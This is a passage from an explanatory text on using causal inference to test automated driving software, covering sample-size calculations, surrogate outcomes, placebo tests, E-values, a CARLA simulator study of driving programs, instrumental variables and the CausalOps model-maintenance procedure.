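Suppose glare raises the probability of a failure from *p*₁ = 1 in 10,000 to *p*₂ = 2 in 10,000. An engineer wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. In a randomised experiment with two equal groups, each group needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)² ≈ 7.84 × 0.0003 / 0.0001² ≈ 235,000

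independent runs. The value 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. Even with this many runs, the engineer can expect only about 24 failures without glare and 47 with it.

In *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables*, Foster, Hierons and colleagues (2025) ran driving scenarios in CARLA that averaged about 13 minutes each. At that speed, the 470,000 runs would take one machine almost 12 years.

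Road data require even more encounters because the groups are unequal in size. If 5 per cent of encounters have glare, the engineer needs about 161,000 encounters with glare, which requires a log of about 3.2 million encounters. Adjusting for confounders usually raises the number further. The encounters must also be independent, so a hundred images of one cyclist do not count as a hundred encounters.

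Effects on more frequent outcomes take far fewer runs to detect. Detecting an increase from 1 to 2 in 100 takes about 2,300 runs per group. Detecting a rise of 0.5 m/s² in average required braking, with a standard deviation of 3 m/s² between runs, takes about 560 per group. It is therefore practical to study missed objects and criticality metrics, but not crashes.

### Required braking is not a crash

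An outcome that researchers measure in place of the one they care about is a surrogate outcome. A condition can improve the surrogate and still make the real outcome worse. Suppose a vehicle slows down in rain, but rain also makes the road slippery:

- rain → speed → required braking → crash
- rain → available braking → crash

The table shows 10,000 invented encounters in each kind of weather. For simplicity, the vehicle crashes whenever it needs more braking than the road allows.

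| | Dry | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters that require 2 m/s² | 9,000 | 9,800 |
| Encounters that require 5 m/s² | 990 | 195 |
| Encounters that require 9 m/s² | 10 | 5 |
| Average required braking | 2.3 m/s² | 2.1 m/s² |
| Available braking | 7.8 m/s² | 3.9 m/s² |
| Crashes | 10 | 200 |

Rain lowers average required braking by about a tenth but multiplies the number of crashes by 20. The brake threat number would be a better warning, since its average rises from 0.30 to 0.53. But it doesn't account for whether the vehicle brakes at all, and good grip does not prevent a collision if the software never detects the cyclist.

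An effect on a metric translates into an effect on crashes if the condition affects crashes only through the metric and nothing confounds the relationship between the metric and crashes. Among encounters with the same value of the metric, crashes should then be equally common with and without the condition. In the example, none of the dry encounters that require braking at 5 m/s² end in a crash, but all of the rainy ones do, so required braking fails the test. The test needs crash data, which researchers usually lack when they choose a metric, so it is realistic mainly in a simulator or with data from many fleets.

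### Categories and software versions

Analysts usually divide a continuous condition such as traffic density into categories, and the result depends on how they divide it. Gansch and colleagues calculated that dense traffic multiplies the miss rate of their two-sensor vehicle by 9.64 compared with light traffic, but by 7.46 compared with all traffic that is not dense.

Average traffic appears dangerous or protective depending on what it is compared with. Its RCE is 1.6 compared with light traffic and 0.29 compared with all other traffic, more than half of which is dense. An engineer who read only one of these figures might miss this.

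Wide categories also fail to remove all the confounding. In an invented log, the detector misses 4 per cent of objects in light rain and 10 per cent in heavy rain, and darkness has no effect. Heavy rain accounts for 70 per cent of the rainy encounters in the dark and 20 per cent of those in daylight. An analyst who records only "rain" finds miss rates of 8.2 per cent in the dark and 5.2 per cent in daylight, and attributes the difference of 3 percentage points to darkness. Narrower categories would reduce this error but leave more cells with few or no encounters.

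A software update can change the effect of a triggering condition. Suppose darkness adds 4 percentage points to the miss rate with the old version and 1 point with the new one. A log with equal numbers of encounters from both versions may yield an average effect of 2.5 points, which is wrong for both versions. The analyst should therefore estimate the effect separately for each version.

### Testing the independences in a graph

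A causal graph makes predictions that data can contradict. For every pair of variables without an arrow between them, d-separation gives at least one set of other variables that should make the two independent, provided there are no hidden common causes. In the dusk graph, the hour affects missed cyclists through light and contrast on one path and through traffic on another, and only missed cyclists affect required braking directly. The graph implies, among other things, that

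- light and traffic are independent among encounters at the same hour,
- contrast and the hour are independent among encounters in the same light, and
- required braking and traffic are independent among missed cyclists.

The last prediction would probably fail because queues also slow the vehicle, and the failure would indicate that the graph is missing an arrow from traffic to required braking. Foster and colleagues note that software can derive such tests from a graph.

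Passing these tests is weaker evidence. The luminance graph has an arrow between every pair of its three variables, so it implies no independences and no set of observations could contradict it. A small dataset may also contain too few vehicle failures to reveal a real dependence. A large graph will fail some tests by chance even if it is correct. The friction graph has about forty variables, or about 780 pairs. If 700 of these pairs had no arrow between them and the analyst tested one independence for each at the 5 per cent level, about 35 tests would fail by chance.

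### Placebo treatments

In a placebo test, the analyst replaces the condition with something that cannot affect the outcome and repeats the analysis. The estimated effect should be close to zero.

The easiest placebo test uses random labels. The analyst labels a random half of all drives "glare", estimates the effect and repeats this 1,000 times. About 50 of the estimates should be significant at the 5 per cent level. If 300 are, the confidence intervals are too narrow, perhaps because the analysis treats successive images from one drive as independent. This test cannot detect confounding, because random labels are unrelated to the street or the hour.

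A better placebo has the same confounders as the real condition. The analyst could select only encounters without glare and label each one by whether there was glare at the same crossing at the same time the next day. Glare the next day cannot cause the software to miss a pedestrian today. If the software still misses 3 per cent of pedestrians in encounters with next-day glare and 1.8 per cent in the others, crossings that face the low sun probably have something else in common, such as more parked cars, and the original estimate may include its effect.

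If the difference is zero, the test shows no sign of confounders linked to next-day glare. Confounders that exist only on the day itself, such as a street festival, could still bias the estimate.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Sensitivity analysis asks how much an unmeasured confounder could change the result. The E-value, a measure from epidemiology, condenses the answer into one number.

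Suppose that, after adjustment, the software misses pedestrians three times as often in glare as without it. A hidden cause might be *a* times as common in glare and multiply the miss rate by *b*. On its own, it can produce an apparent risk ratio of at most

*ab* / (*a* + *b* − 1).

The E-value is the strength at which *a* and *b* are equal and this expression reaches the observed ratio. For a ratio of 3, the equation *E*² = 3(2*E* − 1) gives *E* = 3 + √6 ≈ 5.4. For any risk ratio RR above 1, the formula is

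*E* = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

A hidden cause could therefore explain the whole threefold ratio if it were 5.4 times as common in glare and multiplied the miss rate by 5.4. If both numbers were smaller, some effect of glare would remain. One number can be smaller if the other is larger. For example, a hidden cause that multiplied the miss rate by 10 would need to be only about 3.9 times as common in glare.

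The same formula applies to the lower end of the confidence interval. If that is a ratio of 1.5, its E-value is 2.4, and a hidden cause of that strength could be enough to make the interval include 1, the ratio for no effect.

An E-value of 5.4 may sound reassuring, but ordinary variables can be strong enough. In the invented log in which fog looked safe, busy roads had ten times the crash rate of quiet ones in clear weather. Suppose busy roads make up 90 per cent of the driving in glare and 20 per cent of the rest, and glare has no effect. The crash rates are

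- in glare: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1 per million km
- without glare: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 per million km

The apparent risk ratio of 3.25 is due entirely to the type of road. Whether an E-value is high enough therefore depends on which variables the analyst has already adjusted for. The E-value also accounts only for confounding, not for errors such as mislabelled images or missing crash reports.

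### A study with known answers

Researchers can rarely compare a causal estimate with the true value. Foster and colleagues could do so for part of their study because CARLA's public leaderboard, which ranks driving programs, publishes its scoring rule:

score = penalty × share of route completed × (1 − share of route outside the lane).

The penalty is a factor that depends on the infraction, such as 0.7 for running a red light. The researchers tested two driving systems, TCP and CARLA Garage, each in two versions. The privileged version receives the road layout and the positions of other road users directly from the simulator, while the trained version relies on sensors. TCP drove 300 scenarios and CARLA Garage drove 132, with two car models and two versions of CARLA. Each run ended at the first infraction.

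The first analysis estimated the effect of route completion on the score separately for each infraction. This effect should equal the penalty for that infraction. Time outside the lane changes the effect, so the correct regression needs an interaction term, the product of route completion and time outside the lane. The table shows the results for the trained version of CARLA Garage.

| Infraction | True penalty | Estimate with interaction | Estimate without interaction |
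|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.046 |
| Red light | 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Collision with an object | 0.65 | 0.650 | 0.538 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.482 |
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Without the interaction term, the estimates for two kinds of collision were too low, and an engineer would have reported two faults that do not exist. The privileged versions never left their lane, so the omission made no difference for them. Some infractions were too rare to analyse properly. This program hit a pedestrian only once, too few times to calculate a confidence interval.

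The regression was bound to recover the penalties exactly, as the third column shows, because the score contains no random error and the regression had the same form as the scoring rule. Nobody has a comparable formula for failures such as missed cyclists.

The second test was whether a program drives equally well in a different car. Switching from a Lincoln, the only car both trained versions had learned to drive in, to a BMW Isetta lowered their average penalty factor by about 0.11, which means more or worse infractions. When the researchers used half the data, so that no route appeared with both cars, the estimates were similar (0.115 and 0.102).

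The privileged version of TCP did slightly better (by 0.013) in the BMW. Some scenarios placed the vehicle just in front of a red light, where it had already committed an infraction, and this happened less often with the smaller BMW. Changing the car therefore had a real effect in the simulator, but the effect was unrelated to driving ability.

### Hidden traffic and an instrument

The third test by Foster and colleagues involved hidden variables. They tested whether a newer version of CARLA needs more computing time per simulated second. The numbers of pedestrians and vehicles affect both the length of a drive and the computing time, but the standard logs don't include these numbers.

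An instrumental variable can sometimes replace the missing data. It must affect the condition, affect the outcome only through the condition, and share no causes with the outcome. Foster and colleagues used route length as the instrument. If an extra kilometre adds 100 simulated seconds and 450 seconds of computing time (invented figures), each simulated second takes 450 / 100 = 4.5 seconds to compute. The division assumes both relationships are linear.

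To check the method, the researchers modified TCP to record the hidden variables and found those for CARLA Garage in its code. They then adjusted for these variables in the usual way and used the result as a benchmark, without which they could not have known which estimates to trust. The instrumental estimates had a median error of 0.31 seconds. Estimates that ignored the hidden variables had a median error of 0.001 seconds, evidently because the confounding was weak.

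In the instrumental estimates, the new version was slower for all four programs. The benchmark confirmed this for three. For the fourth, the benchmark difference is 0.65 seconds with a standard error of about 0.26, so the new version was probably slower there as well. Foster and colleagues counted the test as passed because the confidence intervals for the two versions overlapped slightly, but overlapping intervals do not rule out a significant difference.

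Good instruments for triggering conditions are hard to find. Cloud cover changes glare, but it also darkens the whole street, so it affects misses in a second way. Random assignment of lens hoods would qualify if the hood changes only glare.

### Keeping the model current

An estimate can become outdated after a software update, a new sensor or an extension of the ODD. In *CausalOps*, Maier, Schlattl and colleagues (2023) propose a procedure for documenting causal models and keeping them current. They adapted it from DevOps, which links software development and operation, and call it a first draft.

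| Stage | Main task | Examples of records |
|---|---|---|
| Arrange | Define the purpose and choose experts | Context, requirements, model card (a short summary) |
| Create | Build the graph and estimate probabilities | Report on the experts' decisions |
| Test | Check the model against requirements and data | Technical test report |
| Publish | Deliver a fixed version and train users | List of compatible model and data versions |
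| Operate | Use the model and judge whether it serves its purpose | Practical test report, list of bugs |
| Monitor | Track errors and collect new data | Performance logs, updated requirements |
| Document | Record methods and decisions throughout | Process documentation |

The report on the experts' decisions could be especially useful in a safety review. If the lidar experts had recorded why they left traffic density out of their first graph, a reviewer could have questioned the reason before anyone collected data.

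The version list helps engineers decide what to re-estimate. In the dusk graph, a new detector changes how contrast and traffic lead to missed cyclists, but not how the hour affects light or traffic, so engineers can keep the old probabilities for light and traffic and have to relearn only the miss rates. A new headlight would also change the link between light and contrast.

Maier and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a hypothetical emergency braking system. Experts on sensors, planning and road physics draw the graph together, and developers turn the experts' expectations, such as that intense rain makes a crash more likely, into automatic tests. In the research project behind the proposal, group discussions helped find relevant variables, while interviews with single experts worked well for setting the graph's arrows and probabilities.

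Such a test would have flagged the simulated junction, where heavy rain had almost no effect. But the expectation behind a test can be wrong. A test requiring that brighter objects be easier to detect would have rejected the correct result in the luminance example and accepted the confounded one. A failed test is therefore a reason to investigate the model, not to change it until the test passes.

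Maier and colleagues offer no evidence yet that their procedure leads to better estimates. Checking forecasts during operation cannot confirm an effect either, because models with different arrows can predict equally well. To check the effect, the operator has to change the condition for some vehicles and not others, as in the lens hood trial.
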